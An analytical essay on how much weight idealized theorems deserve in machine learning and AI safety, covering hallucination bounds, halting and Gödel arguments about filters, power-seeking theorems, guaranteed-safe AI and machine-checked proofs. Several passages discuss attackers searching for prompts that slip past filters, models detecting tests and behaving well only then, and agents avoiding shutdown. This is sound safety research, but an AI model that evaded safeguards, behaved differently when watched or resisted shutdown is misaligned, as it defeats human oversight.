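The key quantity is $\hat{M}$, the share of training documents whose fact appears in no other training document. Alan Turing and I. J. Good showed that this share estimates the probability that the next document will contain a fact not seen before. A calibrated model must assign about that much probability to unseen statements. Nearly all of these are false, and the model has no way to distinguish the true ones, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods.

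Let $k$ be the number of true statements of this kind divided by the number of false ones, and let $n$ be the number of documents. For any training algorithm, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \hat{M} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{3k}{\delta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The probability is over the training documents and also over which statements happen to be true.

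Suppose there are 100 million documents about people's lunches, 20% of them contain a fact found nowhere else, and there are 100,000 false statements for every true one. With $\delta = 0.01$, the last two terms are 0.003 and 0.0006. A perfectly calibrated model must therefore hallucinate in at least 19.6% of its statements about lunches.

A model that only repeats lunches from its training data never hallucinates. This is consistent with the theorem because the model is miscalibrated. It assigns all its probability to the known lunches, although they account for only about 80% of future text. Its miscalibration is therefore about 0.2, which reduces the theorem's lower bound on its hallucination rate to zero.

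The bound for large datasets also depends on regular probabilities, the assumption that after training, every unseen statement is expected to be equally common in future text. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without this assumption, the bound becomes vacuous once the dataset is large enough. In the lunch example, dropping the assumption multiplies the 0.003 by the number of documents, so the bound becomes vacuous after fewer than 70 documents.

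The assumption that models are calibrated is plausible for pretrained models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) shows that if a model fails a simple version of calibration, rescaling its probabilities would lower the training loss. Training that can approximate this rescaling should therefore remove most of the miscalibration. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning. A chatbot that has gone through both stages may therefore not satisfy the theorem's main assumption.

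The 2025 paper also extends the theorem to prompts and to models that can answer "I don't know", and improves the bound for facts with few false alternatives. A person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so at $\delta = 0.01$ the original formula subtracts 0.82 and is vacuous. The corresponding term in the new theorem is only 2/364. If 20% of 100 million training examples about birthdays each contain the only mention of a particular person's birthday, the new theorem guarantees that a calibrated model has an error rate of at least about 18%.

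The bound's exact numbers are hard to test. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) treated it as an equation and tried to estimate the coefficients, which varied widely with the model and the data. The miscalibration term also depends on the true distribution of facts, which researchers often can't observe. The study therefore relies only on the qualitative relationship, that facts seen once and good calibration together tend to produce hallucinations.

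Kalai and Vempala state that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable. For instance, they see no statistical reason for models to invent references to books and articles, because most real publications appear many times in the training data. A developer can use the theorem to decide where to expect errors after pretraining, but not to predict a finished product's error rate.

### Tests that reward guessing

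Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist, even though later training can reduce them, because of the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, while admitting doubt earns none. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty, and the tenth gave partial credit.

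"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns one point and an abstention earns zero. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of −6, and the model does better to abstain.

The proof that guessing maximizes the score under ordinary grading is trivial, and its assumptions describe most of these benchmarks accurately. But it doesn't establish the causal claim that such grading keeps hallucinations common, since other parts of training could also be responsible. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), for example, argues that a reward model that favors long, confident answers also encourages fabrication. Researchers could test the causal claim by training copies of the same model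 with different scoring rules and comparing how often each makes false statements.

### Proofs about all computable questions

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach a stronger conclusion with a method called diagonalization. They define a "ground truth" as any function that gives exactly one correct answer to every question, and a hallucination as any difference from that function. They then build a ground truth that disagrees with every model on a list. Here is a version with three models and three yes-or-no questions:

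| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **Yes** | No | No |
| Model 2 | No | **No** | Yes |
| Model 3 | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Ground truth | No | Yes | No |

Each correct answer is the opposite of the answer in bold, so every model is wrong at least once. If the correct answer to question $i$ instead differs from the answers of all the first $i$ models, each model is wrong infinitely often. This is possible when questions have unlimited possible answers.

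The main theorem states that for every computable language model, there is a computable ground truth on which the model fails infinitely often, however long it is trained. The proof starts with a model and constructs a ground truth on which it fails, just as Reddi and colleagues fixed Adam's settings before constructing a problem on which it failed. But the answers to real questions aren't chosen to make a particular model fail. The ground truth in the theorem is also computable, so some other program answers every question correctly.

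Xu and colleagues infer that, because their formal world is part of the real world, hallucination can't be eliminated in the real world either. This doesn't follow, because a model that can't learn every computable function may still learn the ones that people ask about.

Another version covers whole classes of models. For example, there is a single ground truth on which every model that runs in polynomial time fails. Some of these failures concern recognizable tasks, such as listing all strings of length $n$ made from two letters. At $n = 50$ there are about $10^{15}$ strings, too many for any chatbot to print. A chatbot could say that it can't print them, but under the formal definition that reply would still count as a hallucination because it isn't the list.

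Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that doesn't hallucinate in the ordinary sense. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise replies "I don't know". In an earlier paper, Xu and colleagues granted that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but argued that a useful one must eventually answer a question outside its training data, and that its answer will be wrong in some formal world. That is true, but the answer may still be right in the real world. The better objection to the database system is that it can't do most of what people want from a chatbot.

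Suzuki and colleagues object that infinitely many failures can have a tiny total probability. If a user picks the number 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on, a system that fails on every number above 20 fails on infinitely many numbers but has less than a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any given query. They prove that a single training algorithm can, for every ground truth and every distribution of questions, make the probability of hallucination as small as desired, given enough correct training data.

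Their algorithm memorizes answers to short questions. For a 27-character alphabet, questions of up to 20 characters and a 1% error rate, their formula requires more than $10^{34}$ examples. They acknowledge that the required amount can be huge, and they don't claim that practical models need that much. Their theorem is therefore no better a guide to real error rates than the one they were responding to. It does show that a model can fail on infinitely many questions and still rarely fail in use, as long as users draw their questions from the same distribution as the training data.

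*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) proves a narrower result than its title suggests. The paper treats a model's internal components as bidders competing to influence an answer. It shows that when they compete over a fact they all hold, no way of combining them can satisfy all four of a set of desirable conditions, which include truthful reporting and not creating unsupported confidence. Karpowicz states that this doesn't prove that every model or every query must fail, and that the excess confidence can accompany a correct answer. The theorem therefore can't be used to estimate how often answers are false.

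### Halting and Gödel

Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether that program eventually stops (the halting problem). *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) applies this result to AI. If any harmless program is followed by an instruction to cause harm, the combined program is harmful exactly when the original one stops. A checker that always recognized harmful programs would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

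The conclusion is that every checker misjudges some program or never reaches a verdict on it. A checker can still avoid approving anything harmful by rejecting every program that it can't prove safe within an hour. Its only mistakes will then be rejections of harmless programs. Developers can also limit programs to, say, a million steps on a given input, and a checker can in principle simulate every step.

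A defender of the argument can reply that such a checker might reject every useful AI system. This is a serious practical problem, since nobody knows how to prove that a large neural network is harmless, or even how to define "harmless" precisely enough for a proof. But the problem would be just as serious if the halting problem were solvable. The theorem concerns all possible programs and doesn't show that the ones developers want to run are among the hard cases.

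Gödel's incompleteness theorem states, roughly, that any consistent set of mechanically checkable axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) uses Gregory Chaitin's version to argue that any set of safeguards will let some harmful prompts through.

Chaitin's version concerns the statement "every program that prints $x$ is longer than $n$ bits", where $x$ is a string of text. The statement is true of nearly all strings, because there are only finitely many short programs. Suppose a reliable proof checker accepted a proof of it for some $x$. A program could then search through all possible proofs until it found such a proof, and print the $x$ it concerns. This program needs only about $\log_2 n$ bits to store $n$, plus a fixed amount of code, so for large $n$ it is shorter than $n$ bits. That contradicts the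 proved statement, so no such proof exists when $n$ is large.

In Vassilev's proof, $x$ is a prompt that a policy forbids, but the unprovable statement is about the length of programs that print $x$, not about whether $x$ is forbidden. The search program goes through the forbidden prompts one by one, so the proof assumes that a program can identify them. A one-line filter can perfectly enforce a policy that forbids every prompt containing the letter "q", and the theorem applies to this policy as much as to any other. So the theorem doesn't imply that some prompts evade every filter. A proof assistant would not catch this error, because the error is in how the formal statement is interpreted.

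Vassilev also cites measurements by Zou and colleagues, who in 2025 reported a nearly perfect success rate for prompt-based attacks on agents built from language models. These measurements are far better evidence that those agents' safeguards were inadequate than the theorem is, but they don't show that better safeguards are impossible.

### When someone is looking for the failure

These replies depend largely on failing inputs being rare, and rarity protects less against an attacker. Suppose a filter misses one in a million variants of a harmful request. If 10,000 ordinary users each send one variant at random, the chance that any gets through is about 1%. An attacker who automatically tries a million independent variants has a 63% chance of success, and one who learns from failed attempts may need far fewer.

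For this reason, Suzuki and colleagues' argument works much better for hallucinations than for deliberate misuse. People who ask a chatbot about history aren't usually searching for a question it will get wrong, but people who want help with a crime may keep trying prompts until one works.

A theorem that a failing input exists is of limited use because an attacker still has to find that input. The diagonalization and halting arguments put no limit on how long the search takes, and the failing input might be longer than any prompt the system accepts. Wolf and colleagues' theorem is more informative because it gives a length for the failing input. If a model meets their assumptions, a prompt of only a few sentences can make it fail, so a search is much more likely to succeed.

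Abstaining helps against an attacker only if the system reliably recognizes when to abstain. A checker that approves only what it can prove safe does this, provided its definition of "safe" is right. A chatbot that has merely learned to refuse is less reliable, because an attacker can search for harmful requests it fails to recognize. Developers can measure this risk by recording how skilled testers' success rate rises with the number of attempts they are allowed.

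## Arguments for giving idealized theorems more weight or less

The dispute over impossibility theorems is mostly about what follows from assumptions that few people reject. A more general question is how much false assumptions should count against a theorem. Economists and biologists have argued about this for decades, because they too rely on models they know to be unrealistic.

### Judging theories by their predictions

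The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defense of unrealistic assumptions in a 1953 essay, *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. He argued that the only way to tell whether a theory is realistic enough is to see whether it predicts well enough for the purpose at hand, or better than other theories do. In the essay's most famous example, an observer accurately predicts an expert billiard player's shots by falsely assuming that the player solves complicated equations before each one.

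In *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, Mäki argues that Friedman's essay is ambiguous and inconsistent enough to support several positions. On the strictest reading, people should judge a theory only by its predictions and ignore its assumptions. But someone who had tested only the infinite-width kernel's correct prediction about pooling would have had no warning that its prediction about depth was wrong. To judge which untested predictions will hold, a reader has to ask which assumptions are false and which predictions depend on them.

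In *Camaleones*, the finance professor Paul Pfleiderer (2014) adds that a search through enough theories will always turn up absurd ones that fit the data. In one of his examples, the height of Oscar-winning actors determines US inflation. People reject this theory because of its assumptions, however well it fits. *カメレオン* (himaginary, 2014) quotes a passage in which Pfleiderer treats background knowledge as a Bayesian prior. Suppose someone gives the actor theory a one-in-a-million chance, then sees a result that is 100 times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. They should still give it only about one chance in 10,000.

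Pfleiderer accepts the billiards example, but for reasons that often don't apply elsewhere. An expert who has practiced for 10,000 hours at 100 shots an hour has seen the results of a million shots. The observer also knows the rules, the table and the player's goal. The same reasoning applies to the power-seeking theorems. An agent that has played a game millions of times may well act as if it had computed the optimal policy. It gets no such practice at deciding whether to resist a real shutdown, so there is much less reason to assume it would act optimally then.

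Tests of predictions can also be hard to interpret. *Friedman and Machlup on the Significance of Testing Economic Assumptions* (Melitz, 1965) distinguished the postulates that generate a hypothesis from auxiliary assumptions about the setting of the test. If the auxiliary assumptions are false, the results carry less weight. For instance, the human judges' mistakes in three-turn debates are weak evidence against the debate theorem, because those debates didn't meet its conditions.

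### Chameleon models

Pfleiderer mainly objects to how people use models. A "bookshelf model" shows what follows from some assumptions, whether or not they describe the world. It becomes a "chameleon" when people offer it as a guide to policy but call it mere theory once someone challenges its assumptions.

Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, quotes a passage from Pfleiderer that explains how this can happen without dishonesty. An economist, Q, proves X under certain assumptions. Other people write "Q shows that X" and begin to treat X as plausible in the real world. When a skeptic questions the assumptions, they answer that all models are unrealistic, or that everyone should take X seriously until data refute it.

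Pfleiderer invents a model to show how little a model's existence proves. In it, bank managers have limited attention and will cheat shareholders whenever they notice an opportunity. Complicated debt takes up their attention, so it is efficient for banks to borrow heavily and in complicated ways. The model is consistent and even testable, since it predicts that debts will get more complicated as opportunities to cheat increase. But nobody should take it seriously. For one thing, if managers choose the bank's debts, they have no reason to choose ones that stop them from cheating.

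The proof for PD-DPO, a preference-training method, covers a different algorithm from the one tested, so the method's comparison table could easily mislead readers. Someone who repeats only the table's "theoretical guarantees" would be using a theorem about one algorithm as a reason to choose another.

Pfleiderer proposes filtering models before applying them, by comparing their assumptions with what people already know and asking whether they omit anything important. A model of auctions in which all bidders are identical and have the same information may be worth studying, but a government shouldn't rely on it to sell radio spectrum. The economist Paul Krugman, whom himaginary also quotes, asks whether an assumption is realistic enough for the modeler's purpose. In the formula for how far a proof should move belief, this filter sets the starting value of $b$, the credence in the bridging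 premise.

The filter allows working backward from a conclusion to the assumptions it needs. Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller identified conditions under which a firm's mix of debt and shares doesn't matter, and Pfleiderer values their result because it also points to what could make the mix matter. The theorems on catastrophic Goodhart are useful in the same way because they identify heavy-tailed reward errors as something for developers to look for.

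Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, reply that economists should test dubious models rigorously instead of rejecting them in advance. Pfleiderer anticipates this argument in his essay and answers that decisive tests are rare in economics because they need natural experiments that seldom occur.

Machine learning researchers can often train another network, so Hatcher and Minford's advice suits them better. A strict filter might have rejected the theory behind μP because no network is infinitely wide, yet its predictions about learning rates held at every width Yang and Hu tried. Filtering matters more when a test would be very expensive or dangerous, or when the system doesn't exist yet.

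### Agreement among false models

In 1966, the biologist Richard Levins proposed another way to learn from unrealistic models. He argued that modelers should build several models with a common core but different simplifications, and trust the conclusions that all of them share. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies" (quoted in Harris 2021, *The epistemic value of independent lies*).

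Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, works through an example about predators and prey. If $V$ is the number of prey and $P$ the number of predators, the simplest model is

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = rV - aVP, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = abVP - mP.$$

Here $r$ is the growth rate of the prey and $m$ is the death rate of the predators. The numbers $a$ and $b$ determine how fast predators catch prey and how many offspring they have as a result. Setting both rates of change to zero gives the average populations, $V = m/(ab)$ and $P = r/a$.

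A pesticide that kills both species lowers $r$ and raises $m$, so the average number of prey goes up. For example, if $a = 0.01$ and $b = 0.1$, and spraying lowers $r$ from 1 to 0.8 and raises $m$ from 0.5 to 0.7, the averages change from 500 prey and 100 predators to 700 prey and 80 predators, which makes the problem worse if the prey are the pest.

The simplest predator-prey model is unrealistic because, without predators, the prey would multiply forever. But if the environment can support at most 2,000 prey, spraying still raises the number of prey from 500 to 700 and lowers the number of predators from 75 to 52. Spraying still increases the prey if there is a limit on how much each predator can eat. The simplest model also predicts that both populations will oscillate forever, but they don't once the prey population is limited. Comparing the models therefore shows that the result about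 spraying depends on the core, while the endless oscillation depends on a convenient simplification.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among models guarantees a conclusion only if at least one of the models is true. Modelers usually know that all of them are false, and the models may share an error. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that models are usually partly true. Suppose the models share a common core $C$ but make different simplifications $V_1, V_2, \ldots$. If $C$ and $V_i$ together imply the result $R$ for every admissible simplification $V_i$, then $C$ alone implies $R$. Observations are still needed to support $C$.

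Harris distinguishes agreement among models from agreement among instruments. If bathroom scales from several manufacturers all show that someone weighs 300 pounds, the obvious explanation is that the person does weigh 300 pounds, because the weight causes the readings. But the truth of a conclusion doesn't cause a model to imply it, so without some further argument, agreement among false models would be as much of a coincidence if the conclusion were true as if it were false.

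The three main papers on power-seeking fit Levins's pattern. The second paper drops the first's assumption of optimal policies and still concludes that avoiding shutdown is likely, so the conclusion doesn't depend on perfect optimization. But all three give permuted goals or parameters equal weight, and Thorstad's strongest objections are to that step.

Suppose a reader gives the shared assumption a credence of 0.2 and optimality a credence of 0.1, and treats the two as independent. A theorem that needs both has a bridging premise with a credence of 0.02. If a later theorem doesn't need optimality and adds nothing equally doubtful, that credence can rise to 0.2. Further theorems that need the same shared assumption can't raise it higher.

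### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues argued in April 2026 that deep learning theory should become a kind of mechanics, modeled on physics. The theory would start from the equations of training and make quantitative predictions that experiments can check. It could use provisional assumptions about a network's weights or how they change, but theorists would eventually have to explain those assumptions from first principles. This standard is stricter than Friedman's, because good predictions alone would not be enough.

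Physicists accept quantum mechanics despite its strange assumptions, which can be used to defend idealized theorems in other fields. Pfleiderer considers physics a bad comparison for economics, where nobody can confirm predictions to many decimal places. Simon and colleagues have a better case for comparing deep learning to physics, because researchers know the exact rule that updates a network, can record every weight and gradient, and can repeat a run with one setting changed. They see the main obstacle as the complexity of training rather than any inability to observe it.

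The central flow, the unproved equation for gradient descent at the edge of stability, is a good example of the kind of theory Simon and colleagues want, because experiments confirmed its numerical predictions. Those predictions became less accurate at large step sizes, and Simon and colleagues think theorists should state such limits along with the theory.

They hope that such a theory will eventually provide rigorous foundations for AI safety. They also argue that governments will find it difficult to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly. But they expect the theory to fail in many small, handcrafted or otherwise special cases. Engineers can usually accept such failures, but attackers look for them. A theory that accurately predicts a chatbot's average refusal rate may not help predict how it responds to the worst prompt. A worst-case theorem can be more useful for that,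 even if its numbers are much less accurate.

### Evidence about systems that nobody has built

AI safety researchers have a special reason to want theorems. They can test today's models, but the greatest dangers may come from much more capable ones, which might behave differently or detect a test and behave well only while it lasts. If a failure would be catastrophic, researchers need evidence before it happens, and on this view proof may be the only good evidence available by then.

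Defenders of theory on AI safety forums point out that a theorem covers every system that meets its assumptions, including systems nobody has built yet. For example, Turing's halting theorem applies to programs written decades after the proof. These defenders recommend starting with assumptions weak enough that any real computer satisfies them, then gradually building stronger results and checking each step by experiment. If a system violates the assumptions, they blame the choice of assumptions, not theorems in general.

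Critics of giving idealized theorems more weight answer that a system can violate an assumption in ways nobody thought of. Weak assumptions also tend to give weak conclusions. The halting theorem, for example, settles little about the particular programs that developers want to run.

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious use of proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their framework has a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier must prove that, according to the world model, the AI meets the specification or has a high enough probability of meeting it. For an AI that runs a power grid, the world model would cover power lines, demand and weather, and the specification might limit the chance of a blackout.

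This plan is attractive partly because its guarantee doesn't require a theory of the AI's goals or of how training shaped it. The bridging premise is mostly about the power grid, which engineers already understand fairly well. But a more capable AI may be better at finding actions whose effects the world model gets wrong, much as a policy can find replies that a reward model overrates. The overall risk could then be far higher than the proved figure, because most of it would come from the chance that the world model is wrong.

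The Alignment Research Center has looked for a less demanding alternative to proof. Its theory program studies "heuristic arguments", which estimate a network's behavior from its weights. These arguments assume that quantities are unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise.

Suppose a network does harm only when two internal conditions hold together, and each holds on one input in 10,000. If researchers assume the conditions are independent, they estimate the chance of harm at one in 100 million. If they find that the first condition nearly always triggers the second, the estimate rises to almost one in 10,000. Estimating risk this way could reveal failures too rare to appear in ordinary testing, and researchers could repeat it for each new model. But they would need reason to believe they had found the connections that matter to the estimate.

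The UK AI Security Institute's theory program, which includes work on prover-estimator debate, looks for guarantees that hold if training gets close enough to an ideal outcome. Experiments then have to establish how close real training gets.

### Whether the assumptions carry over

The argument from future systems has an obvious weakness, because a theorem is evidence about later models only if they satisfy its assumptions. Nobody has tested whether they do, just as nobody has tested whether later models will resemble today's in the ways needed for current experiments to be evidence about them.

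Greater capability doesn't automatically make an idealized theorem apply in practice. The original debate theorem assumes optimal players, but debaters can become far more capable than any person and still fall short of optimal play, so obfuscated arguments remain possible.

A proof has no automatic advantage over an experiment, but it can help if its assumptions are easier to ensure or check than its conclusion. Developers can make some assumptions true by design. For example, if they stop every program after a million steps, a theorem about programs that stop within a million steps applies however clever the program is, as long as the program can't interfere with the mechanism that stops it.

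Researchers can't safely test whether a superhuman system would seize control if it had the chance, but they can check some of a theorem's assumptions on a new model before giving it any power. For example, they can measure the tail of a reward model's scores without deploying anything. A theorem that connects a safe measurement to a dangerous outcome is therefore valuable even if the measurement is imperfect, as any sample of scores is when the dangerous replies are very rare.

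If an assumption concerns models that don't exist yet, researchers can at least measure how accurate it is for existing models of different sizes. An assumption that becomes more accurate with every increase in size is more likely to hold for future models than one that becomes less accurate. This is still extrapolation, and a new training method could break the trend.

Theorems and experiments can also support each other. Suppose a safety method works on current models, and a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that this result will carry over to future ones. A theorem implies that the method will work if a bridging premise holds, which the reader considers 50% likely. If the experiment and the theorem would fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that both fail is $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$, so the reader should be at least 80% confident in the method. But if anything that made the experiment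 misleading would also break the theorem's premise, the theorem doesn't raise this minimum above the 60% that the experiment already supports. Orzack and Sober raised the same problem of shared errors.

Of the two main assumptions in prover-estimator debate, one might carry over to future models better than the other. Stability is a property of arguments, so measurements made now would remain relevant as debaters improved, unless developers started using debate for questions whose arguments are less stable. The other assumption is that training brings both players close to their best possible payoffs, and developers would have to establish this again for each new generation of models. That would be hard, since the best possible payoff may depend on strategies that nobody has found.

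## How reviewers treat theorems, and what machine-checked proofs change

Some readers may give a theorem more weight than it deserves simply because it is mathematics. *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested a version of this idea on 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees, recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing among foragers and one about how a criminal record affects job applications, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Eriksson added a sentence to one abstract, chosen at random, that described a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and included an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned anything the equation could refer to.

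The abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher on average, but the effect depended on what people had studied.

| Field of degree | People | Average advantage of the added equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

More experience with research did not reduce the effect, which was at least as large among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

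Reviewers at machine learning conferences mostly have technical training, so a nonsensical equation probably wouldn't impress them. Given the spread of ratings in the technical group, an average advantage for the equation above about 3 points is unlikely. But the theorems in safety papers are usually sound mathematics with a loose connection to the experiments, and noticing that loose connection requires knowledge of how training works as well as of mathematics. People in government and journalism also read safety papers, and many of them have the kinds of degrees for which the effect was largest.

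### Pressure to add mathematics

Complaints about theorems in machine learning are old. In 1995, after refereeing papers for NIPS (now NeurIPS), the statistician Leo Breiman wrote in an essay that "our fields would be better off with far fewer theorems" and more scientific inquiry and engineering. The blog post *To theory or not to theory* (2008) quotes the essay with approval and notes that Breiman worked on theory throughout his career, but still expresses a preference for reading papers that offer theoretical insight.

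Lipton and Steinhardt recount that early in Lipton's PhD, an experienced postdoc advised adding more equations to a paper. The postdoc didn't approve of the reviewing system but thought that equations, even ones that are hard to decipher, tend to convince reviewers of a paper's depth. Lipton and Steinhardt borrow the word "mathiness" from the economist Paul Romer, who used it for writing that mixes words and symbols in a way that allows the claims made in words to differ from what is established in symbols.

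Their examples include one of Steinhardt's own papers, which discussed "staged strong Doeblin chains", a technical class of random processes that had little to do with the paper's proposed learning algorithm. Another example is Adam's convergence theorem for convex losses. Even a correct proof would perhaps be unnecessary in an applied paper about nonconvex losses.

A paper can have mathiness without stating a theorem. Lipton and Steinhardt also discuss a paper that argued that neural networks are hard to optimize because of saddle points (where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others) rather than local minima. As evidence, the paper cited a result from physics that local minima in high dimensions are "likely" to have an error "very close" to the best possible. This claim sounds formal, but it could mean that the gap vanishes as the dimension grows or only that the gap is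 small at typical settings, and readers can't check it without knowing which.

### Theorems and acceptance decisions

If reviewers overvalue theorems, papers with them should be accepted more often than equally good papers without them. Two studies of conference decisions offer related evidence, but neither shows whether this happens.

*ResearchStudio-Idea* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2026) used language models to classify 1,947 papers from three machine learning conferences by the kind of idea behind them. One of its 15 patterns, "Prove Equivalence to Unify", covers papers that connect methods by proving them equivalent, much as the DPO paper did. Among the papers that the clustering method could place, this was the main pattern in 30 of the 482 selected for talks (6.2%) and 27 of the 367 rejected (7.4%), a difference small enough to be chance. Some combinations of patterns looked much better.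 Of the papers that combined an equivalence proof with a redesigned generative process, 17 were selected for talks and 3 were rejected, but this pair ranked first in a long list, so some of its success is probably luck.

The comparison leaves out papers that conferences accepted without a talk, unless they were highly cited. It also covers only one use of theorems. A paper that adds a convergence guarantee to a new training method would fall under another pattern.

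Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process*, estimated how often ICLR would accept the same paper again if new reviewers judged it. For 2020 the figure was 66% overall, 68% for theory papers and 59% for computer vision papers. The slightly above-average consistency for theory might mean that reviewers can judge proofs more objectively or that they share the same biases. The theory label is crude, because it was applied to any paper containing a word such as "theorem", "prove" or "bound".

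A direct test would copy Eriksson's design. Researchers could take empirical papers that contain a theorem, remove the theorem from half of the copies, and assign the two versions to reviewers at random. They could also ask reviewers how likely the paper's main claim is to be true, since a theorem could raise a paper's score without changing what anyone believes about real systems.

### What conferences ask for

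NeurIPS requires authors to submit a checklist with each paper, including whether they state the full set of assumptions and provide a complete and correct proof for every theoretical result. Under the guidance on limitations, authors should also point out strong assumptions, discuss how robust the results are when those assumptions fail, and consider how the assumptions might fail in practice.

Authors can answer every question on the checklist honestly without running an experiment. In a paper on fine-tuning, for example, they could state that their theorem assumes a convex loss and acknowledge that neural network losses aren't convex. The checklist doesn't require them to measure how badly their own training runs violate an assumption, or to say which of the paper's claims would still be supported without the theorem.

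Reviewers do raise these problems. In *ActReview*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sorted criticisms from conference reviews into 17 categories, starting from about 500 statements and using both language models and human judgment. Three of the categories concern theory. One covers assumptions that are unrealistic, too strong or poorly justified. Another covers mismatches between theory and practice, such as experiments that don't test what the theorem predicts. The third covers missing theory, such as absent proofs or guarantees.

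Addressing one of these complaints can lead to the other. If a reviewer criticizes a paper for lacking a guarantee, the author can add a theorem, and the quickest one to prove is often the one with the strongest assumptions. The next reviewer may then object that the assumptions are unrealistic. Otherwise, the paper keeps a theorem that was added mainly to satisfy the previous reviewer.

Diaz-Rodriguez advises reviewers to break this cycle by judging a claim's clarity and scope separately from its formal sophistication. Under this advice, reviewers would ask for a "signature", a measurable pattern that would appear in real models if the theoretical idea were right, and for conditions under which the pattern should disappear. They would not demand a complete formalization when the contribution is mostly empirical, or reject a paper mainly because its theorems aren't fully general.

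A hypothetical study in the same paper illustrates this. A theoretical analysis of a single attention layer suggests that longer inputs bias the layer toward the dominant topic. If so, a language model's output should resemble its prompt more closely as the prompt grows from 10 to 200 tokens. A recurrent network, which has no attention layers, serves as a control and should not show the trend.

Testing whether similarity rises with prompt length is better than offering a theorem with no test, but that prediction is easy to satisfy. A longer prompt gives any capable model more information about the topic, and a simple recurrent network may not show the trend just because it is a worse model. A reviewer could ask for a prediction that rival explanations don't share, such as how fast the similarity should rise.

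### Machine checks of published proofs

Reviewers seldom have time to check a long proof line by line. Until recently, checking a single paper with a proof assistant could take weeks of expert work. In *AI4SLT* (February 2026), Zhang, Lee and Liu formalized a body of statistical learning theory in about 30,000 lines of Lean code. People planned the proofs and an AI agent wrote them, and the project took about 500 supervised hours. It also uncovered assumptions that standard textbooks leave unstated.

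By October, checking one paper had become much cheaper. She and Wang (2026), in *KAPPA*, describe a set of language model agents that translate each result and its printed proof into Lean. If a step fails, the agents report the failure instead of looking for a different proof. She and Wang tried KAPPA on three published statistics papers whose authors had later issued corrections, giving it only the uncorrected versions. Each run took two to three hours and cost between $36 and $65. KAPPA found the known error in all three:

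- A paper on comparing forecasts used a measure of evidence whose average is supposed to stay at or below 1, and claimed that this holds whenever the analyst chooses to stop. KAPPA built a counterexample from a single coin flip in which the average is 1.25.
- A paper on heavy-tailed distributions had a true main theorem, but one step of the proof used an inequality in the wrong direction. KAPPA suggested a repair shorter than the authors' own.
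- A paper on a sampling algorithm called one result "a direct consequence" of an earlier theorem. KAPPA proved that the theorem's condition fails when a certain parameter is between 2 and about 2.585. The authors published the same range seven years after the paper.

KAPPA also reported nine problems that no correction had mentioned, and She and Wang confirmed each by hand. Most involved missing conditions in unusual cases, but two were theorems that are false as stated. Neither affects its paper's main result.

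She and Wang chose papers whose errors they already knew about and whose mathematics Lean's library mostly covers, so the perfect score may not carry over to other papers. The models might also have seen two of the corrections in training, but the correction to the sampling paper appeared after their training data ended. The nine extra findings are better evidence that KAPPA can find errors nobody has pointed out.

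*PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a similar tool for authors to use on their own work. Its developers tried it on three of their papers. In one, all twelve results held as printed. In another, the tool proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two that could not be repaired, neither of them a main result. In the third, on estimating treatment effects in extreme conditions, five of the seven results did not hold as printed.

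Three papers by one group suggest that the chance of a flaw in a carefully written appendix is too high to ignore, though they can't establish how common such errors are. In the earlier example, removing a one-in-ten chance of a flaw hardly mattered to a reader who doubted the bridging premise, but it would raise belief in the conclusion by about 0.04 for the reader who gave that premise a credence of 0.9. Checking the proof is therefore more useful when the assumptions are realistic.

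### What Lean can't check

A proof assistant guarantees only the first of the four links from proof to claim. The second link, between the formal statement and the paper's prose, can fail because of a small difference in wording. One of She and Wang's test papers states that there is a constant $C$ such that a certain variance is at most $C/n$ for every sample size $n$. If the Lean version let $C$ depend on $n$, Lean would still accept a proof, but the claim would be trivial. A variance that stayed at 1/4 would satisfy it with $C = n/4$, even though the result is meant to show that the variance shrinks as $n$ grows.

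KAPPA has a separate agent compare each statement with the paper before anyone tries to prove it. In the run on heavy-tailed distributions, this agent rejected a draft that included a false assumption. Anything follows from a false assumption, so Lean would have accepted a proof of the main theorem that established nothing.

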